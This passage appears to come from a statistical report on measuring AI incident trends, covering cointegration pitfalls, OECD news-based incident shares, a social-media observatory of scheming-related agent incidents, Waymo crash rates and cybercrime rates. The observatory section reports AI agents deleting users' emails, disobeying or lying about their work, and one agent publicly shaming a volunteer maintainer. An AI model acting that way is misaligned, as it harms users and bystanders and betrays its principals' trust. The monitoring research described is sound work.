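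Zero has no logarithm, so analysts often add one to every count when some months have no incidents, but this distorts small counts. Suppose use doubles and incidents rise from 1 to 2, exactly in proportion. The logarithm of N + 1 rises by only 0.41, while log use rises by 0.69, which gives a slope of 0.58 instead of 1. If incidents rise from 40 to 80, the slope is 0.98. Using raw counts avoids the distortion, but then explosive growth becomes a problem again.

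Small counts are also noisy. If incidents happen independently, the typical scatter in the logarithm of a monthly count is roughly one divided by the square root of the average count, or about 0.5 for an average of four incidents a month. An unusually high month will probably be followed by a lower one because the luck doesn't repeat. In an Engle–Granger test, that fall looks like a gap closing. Gonzalo and Lee warn that this type of noise, modelled as a moving-average error, makes both tests report far too many links. Agreement between the tests is therefore weak evidence of a link if a product has only a few incidents a month.

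### Breaks such as the launch of ChatGPT

A structural break is a lasting shift in a series' level or trend. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a plausible break in both series, because it brought many new users to AI and gave journalists a reason to cover AI failures. The two series may not have shifted in proportion to each other.

Leybourne and Newbold (2003), in *Spurious rejections by cointegration tests induced by structural breaks*, simulated independent I(1) series, each with a break. All three cointegration tests they examined could falsely indicate a link if the analyst ignored the breaks. With the Engle–Granger test, this happened mainly when the dependent variable had an early break. ChatGPT's launch falls less than a fifth of the way through a monthly incident series that runs from January 2022 to late 2026, but almost three-quarters of the way through one that starts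 in January 2012.

A break can also make a stationary series look I(1), as Campos, Ericsson and Hendry explain in *Cointegration Tests in the Presence of Structural Breaks*. The analyst may then run a cointegration test that is unsuitable for the data. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària (2012), in *The Effect of Structural Breaks on the Engle-Granger Test for Cointegration*, simulated independent pairs in which at least one series was stationary apart from a break in its level or trend. At the stricter 1% level, the Engle–Granger test reported cointegration in 99% of runs for most combinations with 50 observations, and in practically all runs with 100. These rates depend on the sizes and dates of the breaks, and larger breaks sometimes moved the statistic towards the correct result.

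Yule's marriages and deaths, the most famous nonsense correlation, provide a real example. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària ran the Engle–Granger test, which is designed to expose such correlations, on his 46 years of data. They obtained statistics of 5.8 and 6.3, depending on which series was the dependent variable. Both are far above Engle and Granger's threshold of 3.17, so the test wrongly indicated a link. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària attribute the result to a break in the death rate around 1889.

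Breaks are less of a problem if they pass from one series to the other. If ChatGPT's launch raised use and incidents rose in proportion, the Engle–Granger test should still find the link in a large sample. But if the launch also changed the trend in the reporting rate, the incident count has a break that use lacks. In Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària's simulations of this situation, the test still found the link with 100 observations, but with 500 it could miss the link if the break was near the middle. For AI incidents, finding the link would also be misleading, because the test would indicate cointegration even though the trend in recorded incidents per use had changed.

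If the analyst knows the date of a break, adding a term for it to the regression works. Kim, Leybourne and Newbold (1999), in *Spurious rejections by Perron tests*, examined unit-root tests in which the analyst puts the break at the wrong date or overlooks a second one. These tests can produce false rejections for a wider range of true break dates than tests that ignore breaks altogether. Some cointegration tests estimate the date from the data. *New improved tests for cointegration with structural breaks* (2007) reports a version with few false findings in small simulated samples. However, Cook (2004), in *Spurious rejection by cointegration tests incorporating structural change in the cointegrating relationship*, found that tests of this general type can also find links between independent series with breaks. Choosing ChatGPT's launch as the break date in advance seems safer than searching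 for the date that gives the clearest result.

### Short samples

Monthly data can make a short history look longer than it is. Hakkio and Rush argued in 1991 that, for testing a long-run property, 120 monthly observations are no different from ten yearly ones. If half of any gap between incidents and use closes within a year, about 6% of the remaining gap closes each month. Ten years will contain only a few episodes in which the two diverge and return, and monthly data record those same episodes in finer steps.

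Zhou's *The Power of Cointegration Tests Versus Data Frequency and Time Spans* shows that this argument has limits. Over spans of 30 to 50 years, monthly data could detect many more real links than yearly data and reduce errors in the false-alarm rate, especially if gaps between the series closed fairly quickly. But Zhou accepts that ten years of data give a test very little power at either frequency, and the AI Incident Database opened only in 2020.

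In short samples, cointegration tests can find false links as well as miss real ones. According to *Income, health, and spurious cointegration* (2024), Cheung and Lai noticed in 1993 that Johansen's tests are seriously biased towards finding cointegration. *Alternative asymptotics for cointegration tests in large VARs* (Onatski and Wang, 2016) explains this bias theoretically for models with many series relative to the number of observations. The more series a model has, the easier it is to find a combination of levels that happens to correlate with a combination of changes. An analyst with 14 yearly incident totals and five measures of use would be close to having that many series relative to observations.

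Using several similar measures can also produce false findings of cointegration. Gonzalo and Lee simulated two series that were not cointegrated but whose shocks had a correlation of 0.99, as might happen with two measures of AI use built from the same company figures. When they left out a lagged change that belonged in the model, the Johansen trace test found cointegration in 70% of runs and the Engle–Granger test in 60%. Including it reduced the false findings to 5% for the trace test but only to 20% for the Engle–Granger test.

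### When a real link seems to be missing

A poor measure of use can cause the opposite error, in which a test misses a real link. *Structural Spurious Regressions and A Hausman-type Cointegration Test* (Choi, Hu and Ogaki, 2005) notes that economic theory often implies cointegration but tests fail to find it. It suggests that one of the variables may have a measurement error with a stochastic trend. For example, statistics on the American money supply include dollars held abroad or used on black markets, amounts that are hard to measure. If the error has a stochastic trend, so does the residual, even if the true demand for money is stable.

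For AI incidents, let M be measured use and m the error in its logarithm, so that log M = log E + m. The log rate that an analyst can compute is

log N − log M = log λ + log p − m

If risk per use and the reporting rate are both constant, reported incidents per use should be stationary apart from chance scatter in the counts. But if the measurement error m has a stochastic trend, the measured rate has one too. Suppose an analyst uses subscriber numbers to measure use, and the number of conversations per subscriber drifts at random by about 5% a month. After 36 months the error will typically be about 0.30, so measured use could be off by a third. The test would probably find no cointegration, and the analyst might conclude that risk or reporting had changed.

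Random errors that soon disappear are less serious because they leave the long-run link intact. A fixed undercount does not affect the test. If a survey always misses 40% of use, m is constant and only the level of the rate is wrong.

Choi and colleagues propose estimating the slope twice, once from the levels of the series and once from their changes. If the series are cointegrated, both estimates should approach the true slope. If the error wanders, the estimate from levels becomes unreliable, but the estimate from changes can still recover the slope. Their test assumes cointegration and rejects it when the two estimates differ too much. For American money demand, the estimates were similar once the model included enough leads and lags, and the test did not reject cointegration. For wages and spending on nondurable goods, it rejected cointegration in every version. They suggest that the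 wage data may contain a wandering error because employers' fringe benefits are hard to measure.

The method would be difficult to use for AI. It requires the error to have no long-run relation to the other variables, but unmeasured use may well grow along with incidents. It also doesn't apply to regressions with a time trend. Monthly changes in small incident counts are mostly due to chance, and Choi and colleagues point out that a small random-walk component is hard to detect with any cointegration test. Comparing several measures of use is more practical.

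### Checks before and after the test

Before testing for a link, an analyst should examine each series separately. The usual Dickey–Fuller test checks only for evidence that a series returns to its average. Gonzalo and Lee recommend also checking the opposite tail of the statistic's distribution, where an explosive series would show up. The analyst should check both the raw numbers and their logarithms this way, since accelerating growth can remain after taking logs. A unit-root test on the monthly changes helps show whether the growth rate itself wanders.

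A plot of the log series can suggest whether the trend is straight, curved or broken, but a unit-root test may not confirm it. *Income, health, and spurious cointegration* warns that such tests are unsuitable for distinguishing a curved fixed trend from a stochastic one. The analyst should therefore try more than one trend shape, include a break at ChatGPT's launch, and repeat the analysis with different starting dates and numbers of lagged changes. A link that appears in only one version of the analysis is weak evidence.

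Gonzalo and Lee advise running both tests. If only the Johansen test finds a link, explosive growth or a badly modelled trend is a likely reason. If both tests find a link, the analyst still has to consider breaks and noisy counts, which can produce false results in either test.

If neither finds a link, the analyst should test the log rate again with other measures of use, such as conversations instead of subscribers. If the rate wanders with one measure but stays steady with another, the fault is probably in how use was measured, because the choice of measure can't change how many incidents happened or how many people reported them.

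## Trends in incident databases built from news and social media

Worldwide AI use is hard to measure, so two large monitoring projects compare their incident counts with the volume of news or social media posts about AI, which is easy to count. In the OECD's monitor, incidents have grown no faster than AI news. But the Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that searches social media for AI systems acting against their users' wishes, found incidents growing almost three times as fast as posts on the subject.

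### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD's monitor charts incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI-related news events it receives from Event Registry. According to the OECD's description of the method, about 1,000 AI events a day yield around ten entries, or about 1%, but the same description also gives an average of 30 entries a day, which would be 3%. The monitor's total rose from about 18,100 in early October 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, or roughly 25 entries a day, though some of these may be older events that the OECD added while relabelling its records.

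The OECD writes on the monitor's page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". In January, at AAAI, a large academic AI conference, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of reported incidents was rising while their rate relative to all AI events was stable. Both findings suggest that stories about harm increased mainly alongside other AI stories.

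The total number of reports can stay level while some themes rise and others fall. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go.

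These measures are relative, so a theme can decline on them while the number of entries about it grows. For example, if privacy entries rise from 20 to 30 a month while all entries rise from 100 to 300, privacy's share falls from 20% to 10%.

The change of method in November 2024 is a bigger problem for the long-run trend. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier system, a language model that judged whether a sentence reported an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot. It was trained on 766 sentences that reported such an incident and 996 similar ones that did not. In a test on 339 other sentences, 89% of its incident labels were correct, and it found 90% of the real incidents.

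That check was easier than the real task because almost three-quarters of the test sentences described incidents, compared with perhaps one to three in a hundred AI news events. When incidents are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong entries than right ones.

The definition changed as well. The Event Registry definition covered "unexpected or unintended" events, including potential harm and departures from expected performance. The OECD's current definition covers harm from the use of AI as well as from malfunctions, so a deepfake scam that works as the fraudster intended clearly qualifies. Dividing by all AI news doesn't correct for such changes, because they affect which events count as incidents but not the total number of AI events. A small change in the share across November 2024 could therefore come from the method alone.

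Hazards also make up much of the total. They accounted for five of the eight entries that the OECD's page listed for 5 December 2026. One piece of news can also produce several entries. News that AI threatened widely used encryption led to at least four in two days. Two covered the same fall in Bitcoin's price, one a cryptocurrency exchange's new security fund, and one browser makers dropping an encryption standard. A researcher interested in harm would do better to count only incidents and check for duplicates.

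### What a steady share can and cannot show

The formula N = E × λ × p helps to show what the division achieves. With A for the number of AI news events, the logarithm of the share is

log N − log A = log E + log λ + log p − log A

The reporting rate, p, depends partly on how much attention the press pays to AI. If newspapers double their coverage of everything to do with AI, p and A both double and cancel out. This is the main strength of the OECD's comparison, since a rise in general interest can push up the raw count without any change in harm.

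Growth in use doesn't cancel out in the same way. The table starts from 10 incidents among 1,000 AI events a day and shows what would happen to incidents' share of AI events in four invented cases.

| What changes | Incidents | All AI events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| The press covers every AI topic twice as much | 20 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| Use doubles, other AI news stays the same | 20 | 1,010 | 2.0% |
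| Use doubles and risk per use halves | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Other AI news doubles | 10 | 1,990 | 0.5% |

The share can double without any change in risk per use, or stay level even as that risk halves. It can also fall by half because there are many more stories about AI investment, new products or election promises, which don't make AI safer.

To get from the share to recorded incidents per use, an analyst also needs to know how AI news has grown relative to use:

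N / E = (N / A) × (A / E)

Suppose incidents stay at 1% of AI news while AI news doubles, so recorded incidents also double. Recorded incidents per use would fall by half if use quadrupled over the same period, but rise by a third if use grew by 50%. The OECD's result is compatible with both, so we can infer little from it about risk per use without a measure of use.

The share is a fairly precise measure of attention. A monthly count of 300 entries varies by about 6% through chance alone, so a lasting change of a fifth in the share should show within a few months, even if stories that come in waves add some variation. The steady share is therefore evidence against reading the raw count as a sign that harm is taking over the news about AI.

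Even this reading assumes that editors treat harm like any other AI topic, which they may not. Editors are more likely to cover the first deepfake of a politician than the fiftieth, so the reporting rate for a familiar harm can fall while general coverage of AI keeps growing. Attention can also concentrate on one type of harm. According to the AI Incident Database's roundup for February to April (2026), deepfake scams are prominent in the press and therefore among the database's new entries. Adjusting for the total volume of AI news cannot correct for these shifts, because they change which harms reporters cover.

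### Searching X for misbehaving agents

News reports are a poor source for incidents in which an AI agent ignores an instruction or lies about what it has done, which worry AI safety researchers. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or sending email. If the only damage is a lost folder, newspapers are unlikely to cover it, but the user may well post a screenshot on social media.

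The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, built it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and the first results. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. The incidents it reports are "scheming-related", a wider category that also includes agents openly disobeying their users.

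The search covered posts on X (formerly Twitter) from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones, which left 183,420.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour was a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake. In total, 895 posts scored at least 5, and grouping those about the same event left 698 incidents. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

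The highest-scoring incident, at 8, involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him. But 516 of the 698 incidents (74%) scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so the total is sensitive to small changes in how users present incidents in their posts. If users began to include longer screenshots, some posts that would have scored 4 might score 5, and the count would rise without any change in how agents behave.

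Two people rated 52 posts to check the model's scoring. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement was 0.70 between the two raters and 0.77 between the model and their consensus. That is respectable for such a difficult judgement, but 52 posts are too few to show whether the scoring was equally accurate in October and March. A single model scored the Observatory's whole period, which is an advantage over the OECD's long series.

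Grouping posts into events was also imperfect. The software merged six separate cases in which Claude deleted someone's data, and the researchers had to split them by hand. They also split five posts about Replit, a coding service, into five incidents, although they described one post as a round-up and two as returning to events already in the list. These errors are small compared with the total.

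### The fivefold rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the first 32 days with the last 32 days.

| | 12 October – 12 November | 9 February – 12 March | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |
| Incidents per 1,000 screened posts | 2.1 | 6.0 | × 2.9 |

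The average rose from 2.0 to 10.0 incidents a day, and chance does not explain the difference. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares every day in the first period with every day in the last, gave a p-value of about 5 in a trillion. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs. The test on incidents per screened post gave a p-value below one in a billion.

A regression over all 152 days put growth at about 47% a month. Controlling for the daily number of scheming posts and of negative posts about AI reduced this to about 27% a month. The variance of the daily counts was about 1.8 times what it would be for independent events, as one would expect if incidents come in bursts. The first version of the model did not allow for this, but the trend remained in a version that did (p = 0.006).

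All of these tests treat each day as largely separate evidence, although a new product or a viral story can affect the count for weeks. They clearly show that X users posted many more such cases in February than in October, but they are much weaker evidence that the rise would continue.

Growth did not continue at that pace. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August update, gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 in total. July's count works out to 9.9 incidents a day, almost exactly the rate of February and March. If growth of 47% a month had continued, July would have had about 60 a day. The near-doubling in July that made headlines followed a low June, which had only 5.3 a day.

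The newest figure comes from DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news brief, so it needs some caution. The brief reports a record average of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, but this is only 13% above the rate five months earlier.

If the Observatory kept its method the same, the count halved between March and June and then recovered. Use of agents seems unlikely to have halved in the spring, so something else must have moved the count, perhaps fixes to popular products, the absence of a viral story, or users tiring of the subject. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk openly about problems.

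### What posts about scheming leave out

The comparison with screened posts makes it unlikely that more talk about deceptive AI on X explains most of the rise. If it did, jokes, rumours and vague complaints should have grown about as fast as well-documented cases, but they grew much more slowly.

But the number of people who talk about scheming is a poor guide to the number who run agents, because people can joke about a lying chatbot without ever giving an agent access to files it could delete. If the reporting rate rose 1.7-fold, in line with screened posts, then the number of actual events, E × λ, rose 2.9-fold. If risk per use stayed the same, the use of agents would have had to grow by about 30% a month for four months to account for that rise.

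That is fast but plausible for a new kind of product. OpenClaw, a free framework for building agents, appeared in November 2025, after the Observatory's first month had begun, so its use grew from zero during the period. It was involved in both the matplotlib case and the deleted emails. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list eight other releases of more agentic models during the period. They also accept that wider deployment, heavier use or changes in reporting could explain the result, as could a growing tendency to scheme. Estimating that tendency, they write, would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not, which their method cannot provide.

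The reporting rate may also have changed in ways that the number of screened posts does not capture. The Observatory counts only cases with good evidence. If users learned that people took complaints seriously only when they included a full transcript, the number of well-documented posts would grow faster than the number of other posts. A famous case could have the same effect by prompting people to search their own logs for similar incidents.

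Other limits, if they stay constant, affect the level of the count more than its trend. X users are more likely than most people to work in technology, companies often forbid staff to share transcripts, and a screenshot can be fake. The hardest problem is interpreting an incident. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have pursued its own aim or simply misunderstood, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence could also explain the more severe cases. The harm to the user is the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal for judging whether AI systems are becoming more deceptive.

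### Why the two comparisons disagree

The OECD's share and the Observatory's ratio overlap very little. The OECD's share covers press reports of everything from copyright disputes to robotaxi crashes, while the Observatory's ratio covers posts on X about one type of behaviour, mostly by coding agents. When the press reported the Observatory's July count of more than 300 incidents, the OECD's monitor created a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Agents could therefore misbehave ten times as often with hardly any effect on the OECD's share.

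The OECD and the Observatory also divide their counts by different series. The OECD divides by all AI news, which includes company results, chip exports and new laws. That coverage can grow quickly for reasons unrelated to harm, which lowers the OECD's share. The Observatory divides by posts that mention deception or alarm, a much narrower group. These posts grew only 1.7-fold while new agent products were reaching the market, so the Observatory's ratio could rise more easily. If the Observatory had divided by all posts about AI agents, including positive ones, its ratio might have risen less.

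The Observatory's comparison also covers a shorter period, five months around the launch of several new agents, when an increase was most likely. The OECD's covers years, so it averages such increases with quieter times.

The OECD's steady share and the Observatory's rise don't contradict each other. Harm in general has probably kept pace with AI news, while reports of disobedient agents grew very quickly in one winter. Neither finding establishes whether a given use of AI became more dangerous.

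A more closely matched comparison series would help both projects. The OECD could divide stories about robotaxi crashes by all stories about robotaxis, which would at least keep investment news about chatbots out of the denominator. The Observatory could count every post on X that shows an agent at work, including those in which the agent did what it was told. People would still be more likely to post failures than successes. But if that tendency stayed constant, the share of these posts showing misbehaviour would track risk per use much more closely than a comparison with posts that only discuss scheming.

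## Trends where use is measured: driverless cars and internet crime

For driverless cars, crashes can already be compared with a closely matched measure of use, the number of miles driven. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, and penalises those that don't. A federal order also requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes across the United States, including those that cause only minor damage. Santoro therefore calls autonomous vehicles the one area of AI where the missing denominator is largely not a problem.

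In the formula N = E × λ × p, these records supply E and bring p close to one, so crashes per mile should be close to λ. An analyst can also compare the official records with a news-based database to see how well the news reflects events on the road.

### Press reports and California's crash records

Abraham and colleagues made that comparison in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They took 75 vehicle incidents from the AIID, dated July 2014 to February 2025. No month had more than four incidents, and 57% of the 128 months had none. California's records list up to 22 collisions a month.

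The monthly counts in the two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level of incidents and their recent trend. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, which means the agreement was barely better than chance.

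Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. One phase, "no evidenced occurrence", applies only to months without incidents. The AIID had 46 such months and California had none, so the two could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The AIID series averaged 0.6 incidents a month, so most of its variation is random. Even if its underlying rate had followed California's collisions exactly, the correlation between the two would probably not have exceeded about 0.4.

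The paper gives the overlap between the two series as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. The percentages fit 85 months, so the starting date may be wrong. The error hardly matters for the correlation, which is too small to distinguish from zero with either number of months.

News counts can rise while crashes fall, as happened with the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its service. Its reported collisions in California, which had been six to eight a month, fell to almost none. But press coverage surged, and the AIID recorded slightly more vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before.

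### Incidents per mile

Abraham and colleagues then divided AIID incidents by the autonomous miles that companies reported in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They conclude that growth in use, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents.

The evidence for a falling rate is weak. The p-value was 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear in about 27% of samples even if the rate were constant. That p-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.065 incidents per million miles each month to a rise of about 0.019. Over four years, such a rise would add 0.9 incidents per million miles to an average of 1.67. The calculation uses only 39 incidents, so even a simple comparison of two halves with equal mileage would miss most changes smaller than a factor of two.

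The incidents and the miles also differ in scope. The miles cover only California, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions, and some are not crashes of driverless cars. One entry from 2021, for example, concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Dividing California's collisions by California's miles would avoid both problems and use many more events, since the state has 793 collision reports.

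Whether the count is flat also depends on the period and the method. In a count model of the full decade, reported in the paper's appendix, incidents rise by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007), or about 3.5-fold in total. Dating incidents by their press reports instead gave a downward trend.

The longer period gives some support to the view that incident counts rise because use rises. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the deployment of autonomous vehicles grew roughly a hundredfold. If incidents grew only 3.5-fold, recorded incidents per unit of use fell by well over 90%. A few miscounted incidents could not explain so large a fall, but it could come from safer cars or from journalists losing interest in minor crashes.

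The paper also argues that experts can learn more from the incident list than a statistical model can. Its expert reading assumes that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous, so incidents in an unchanged area of operation depend mainly on miles driven. This fixes λ in advance and attributes changes in N to E. The assumption is sensible, because companies have strong reasons to avoid crashes, but it can't count as evidence that risk per mile did not rise.

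The assumption also leaves out differences between companies. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed more often. The average risk of a driverless mile could therefore rise if Cruise's share of those miles grew, even if neither company's cars became more dangerous.

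### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo has recorded the most driverless miles, with 271.3 million by June 2026. The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

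Waymo's own researchers built the benchmark. They started with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They then raised the injury rate to account for crashes missing from police records, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas.

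The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. It divides the police figure by 0.68, on the assumption that police hear of only 68% of injury crashes. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82% lower. The airbag comparison, which has no such adjustment, also shows an 82% lower rate for Waymo.

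The benchmark doesn't account for some other factors. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage figures are annual averages, so the researchers can't adjust for time of day. None of the cities has much snow. The benchmark also includes all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

A peer-reviewed journal published the method, and anyone can check the crashes against the federal reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo. Outside researchers also depend on Waymo's mileage data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) bases its measure of exposure on the company's disclosures. It also describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human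 drivers. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports, but the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete.

An earlier comparison with human drivers helps show whether Waymo's risk per mile is rising or falling, which the large current gap alone cannot establish. After 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers had found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The advantage is almost the same after 38 times as many miles, which suggests that injury crashes have grown roughly in line with driving. This looks like mechanical co-growth, though the early figure is imprecise because 7.1 million miles would include only about five injury crashes at today's rate. Waymo has also refined its benchmark since then.

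The published figure would also be slow to show a recent change because it pools all driverless miles. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026 and added 50.7 million over the next three months. If its injury rate had doubled in those three months, the advantage would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Quarterly rates would show such a change much sooner.

### When the mix of roads changes

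Even quarterly rates can be misleading if the cars start driving in different places. In the invented example below, a company doubles its mileage and moves most of its driving to quiet streets.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on quiet streets | 20 million | 160 million |
| Crashes per million miles on quiet streets | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Miles on busy streets | 80 million | 40 million |
| Crashes per million miles on busy streets | 4.0 | 4.8 |
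| All crashes | 340 | 384 |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 3.40 | 1.92 |

Driving became 20% more dangerous on both kinds of street, yet the overall rate fell by 44% because quiet streets went from 20% of the miles to 80%. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The count is also a poor guide to the danger, since it rose by 13% while mileage doubled.

Standardisation corrects for this by holding the mix fixed. The analyst takes the rates from year 2 and weights them by the shares of driving in year 1:

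standardised rate = 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 4.8 = 4.08

This is 20% higher than the year 1 figure of 3.40, which matches the true change on each kind of street. If risk had risen on busy streets and fallen on quiet ones, the result would depend on which year's mix the analyst chose, and the separate rates would be more informative than any single average.

The mix of cities where Waymo drives is also changing. Phoenix accounted for 36.5% of its miles up to March 2026 but only 23% in the next three months, as Waymo's mileage grew faster in Los Angeles and other cities. If injury rates in each city stayed at their averages to date, this shift alone would make Waymo's overall rate about 4% higher in those three months than before, and the human benchmark about 7% higher.

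That effect is modest, but comparing whole cities misses changes within them. Waymo says in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) that its operating environment "changed substantially" as it added airport trips and joined up its service area around San Francisco.

Waymo partly deals with this by reweighting the human benchmark to match where its cars drive. This makes the comparison fairer at any one time, but changes in where the cars drive can still affect the trend. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, so moving cars from Los Angeles to San Francisco would increase its average advantage even if the cars drove no better in either city. To track improvement, an analyst would have to keep each city's weight fixed from one period to the next.

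### Dividing internet crime by the size of the internet

Researchers studying internet crime faced the same problem a decade earlier, but with much poorer measures of use. In *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, Jardine (2015) argued that counts of attacks were bound to rise as the internet grew. Jardine divided 13 indicators of insecurity, mostly for 2008 to 2014, by measures such as internet users, websites, web searches and the internet's contribution to the economy.

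| Indicator, 2008–2014 | Change in count | Change after division |
|---|---|---|
| New software vulnerabilities | +18% | −37% per internet user |
| New browser vulnerabilities | +175% | −16% per Google search |
| Malicious web domains | −46% | −67% per registered domain |
| Hijacked computers | −80% | −89% per internet user |
| Web-based attacks | +5,950% | +3,131% per internet user |

Web-based attacks increased 60-fold in total and 32-fold per user, so growth in use explains only a small part of the rise, though attacks per user started to fall after 2012. The other four indicators fell relative to use.

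Jardine's main conclusion, that the rates always looked better than the raw counts, has to be true whenever the denominator grows. If attacks rise tenfold and users double, attacks per user still rise fivefold. It is more useful to know whether a rate rose or fell, and that sometimes depended on the denominator. Between 2008 and 2014 the number of internet users grew 1.9-fold and the number of websites 5.6-fold, so any indicator that grew by an amount in between rose per user and fell per website. New browser vulnerabilities, for example, grew 2.8-fold. Jardine preferred to divide them by Google searches, as the closest measure of browser use. Searches grew 3.3-fold, so vulnerabilities per search fell.

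Some of the denominators also don't measure exposure. Attacks per user is a reasonable rate, because each attack has a target, and the same number of attacks spread over more users leaves each user less likely to be hit. A single software vulnerability, however, can affect everyone who runs the program. If a browser has 20 vulnerabilities and its number of users doubles, the vulnerabilities per user halve, even though each user is as exposed as before. Jardine recognised that the number of programs in use would be a better denominator for vulnerabilities, but nobody had counted them.

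The counts were also weak. Many came from security companies, whose figures for blocked attacks can rise just because they gain customers. Jardine warned that the data gave at best a partial view, and The Register's *Cyber-security's dirty little secret* (2015) stressed how poor the data were. Cobb (2015), in *Sizing cybercrime*, argued that cybercrime "has largely gone unmeasured" by scientific standards. The Waymo comparison is much stronger because the crash counts come from mandatory reports and a mile is the same unit every year.

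### Rare, enormous losses

Security researcher Geer (2015) agreed that counts without a denominator mislead but raised two objections to Jardine's solution. First, the proper denominator is the number of things that could have gone wrong, which is impossible to count because systems are connected. Second, cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events can outweigh all the ordinary ones. The rate of incidents can therefore fall while the chance of a future catastrophe grows.

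American data breaches illustrate the second objection. Jardine (2017), in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong*, presents yearly figures from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which collects disclosed breaches. Breaches averaged 381 a year in 2005–2010 and 498 in 2011–2016, a rise of 31%. Leaving out the unusually low first year raises the earlier average to 430 and reduces the rise to 16%. The yearly count peaked at 676 in 2012 and had fallen to 271 by 2015, so the trend depends heavily on the years chosen.

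The number of stolen records grew far more, from 55 million in 2005 to 2.4 billion in 2016, but a single breach at Yahoo accounted for a billion of the 2016 records. With losses this uneven, a yearly total depends largely on whether a giant breach occurred that year. Dividing by the number of internet users wouldn't smooth out these jumps, because that number changes gradually. Analysts should therefore study the frequency and size of breaches separately, and should not read much into one year with an unusually high total.

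By 2017, Jardine accepted that many security indicators were worsening even relative to the internet's size. One possible explanation in the new paper was the mix of users and devices. Suppose that phones, laptops and internet-connected appliances all become safer, but appliances remain the easiest to hack and their number grows fastest. The overall rate of attacks per device can then rise, the reverse of what happened with the quiet streets.

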